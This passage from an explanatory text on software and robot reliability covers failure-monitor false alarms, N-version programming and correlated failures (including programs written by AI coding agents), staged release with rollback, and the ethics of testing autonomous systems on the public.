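Even a 7 per cent false alarm rate was too high when the response to an alarm was to stop and start again. The researchers assumed that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. For the first policy, catching a failure immediately would save the equivalent of about 0.23 resets, while a false alarm would add about 1.3. There were about six successful runs for every failed one, so even a detector that caught every failure at once would be worth using only if it gave false alarms in less than about 3 per cent of successful runs. For the real monitor,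 which missed some failures and caught others late, the limit was 1 per cent.

These figures include only lost time. If an alarm prevents a burn, many more false alarms are worth tolerating, although staff might switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them needlessly.

Different signals also detect different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines one signal that detects jerky movements well with another that is better at detecting endless repetition. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) pairs a check for erratic movement with a vision-language model that assesses progress.

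### Programs written separately

Engineers often install spare parts in case one breaks, but a second copy of a program has the same faults as the first. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the machine follows the majority. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion.

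Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them on a million random inputs. On average, a program failed on only seven inputs in 10,000, but several programs failed on the same input much more often than independence predicts.

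Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they measured the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

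Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups would have been below one. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes, but not those that two of the three share, including mistakes caused by an error in their common specification.

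Testing also cannot easily show that programs fail independently of each other. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who therefore assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

Redundancy also depends on how the parts work together. If the restaurant robot stopped when either its laser scanner or its camera detected a person, rather than only when both did, it would keep driving towards a child only if both sensors missed the child. However, it would also make more unnecessary stops.

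### Staged release

Developers can also limit the harm from remaining faults by releasing a system in stages. They start with a few machines in places they understand, record what happens, and expand if it goes well. Waymo has similarly restricted driving on freeways and flooded roads, although it did so after failures.

Suppose a new version of the restaurant robot's software spills soup in one delivery out of 10,000. After the first spill, the developer needs a day to notice it and restore the previous version (a rollback). The 1,000 robots make 100,000 deliveries a day, so if all of them have the new version, they will spill soup about 11 times before the rollback. If only 20 robots have it, the first spill will take about five days to appear, but it will probably be the only one. Both plans depend on the robots' logs to alert the developer to spills.

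Repairs can also limit the total number of failures. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work by Peter Bishop that uses this to calculate an upper bound on accidents. In the simplest case, the developer removes each fault after the first failure it causes, so software with at most 20 dangerous faults can have at most 20 dangerous failures, however large the fleet becomes. If one in 50 of those failures injures somebody, the expected number of injuries is at most 0.4. The bound fails if a repair adds a fault, or if the same fault causes failures in several robots before the developer removes it.

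Past operation can also help a developer decide how large the next stage should be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini studied this for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. A simple version starts with a probability θ that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, they cause injuries at an unknown rate λ per hour. After t0 hours without an injury, the chance of another t hours without one is

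(θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−λ(t0 + t))) / (θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−λt0)).

To be cautious, the developer uses the value of λ that makes this chance lowest. That is a rate low enough to be consistent with the clean record, but high enough to cause trouble in the next stage. The table shows the results after 10,000 hours without an injury. The middle column uses Littlewood and Strigini's equal weights for every failure rate, and the last uses a θ of 90 per cent:

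| Length of next stage | Chance of no injury, equal weights | Chance of no injury, θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 91% | at least 99.6% |
| 10,000 hours | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| 90,000 hours | 10% | at least 92.9% |

A developer with little prior evidence should therefore expand in small steps. The developer also needs separate evidence for the 90 per cent, and hours of operation in quiet cafés would not justify moving to a crowded restaurant.

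### Testing on the public

One objection to staged release is that it tests the software on people who never agreed to take part. The company earns the money, while guests and pedestrians bear the risk. In a medical trial, researchers normally have to explain the risks and ask for consent.

Supporters reply that the first users always face some risk because testing cannot remove every fault, and that releasing in small stages exposes fewer people to it. Waiting can also lead to more deaths if the machine is safer than what it replaces. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND estimated that releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

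This reply is strong for machines that replace something as dangerous as human driving, if there is good evidence that they are safer. It is weaker for a robot that mainly saves a restaurant money, though guests who dislike the robot can eat elsewhere. Pedestrians cannot choose which cars use the street, which is a good reason for regulators, rather than companies alone, to decide when a self-driving fleet may expand.
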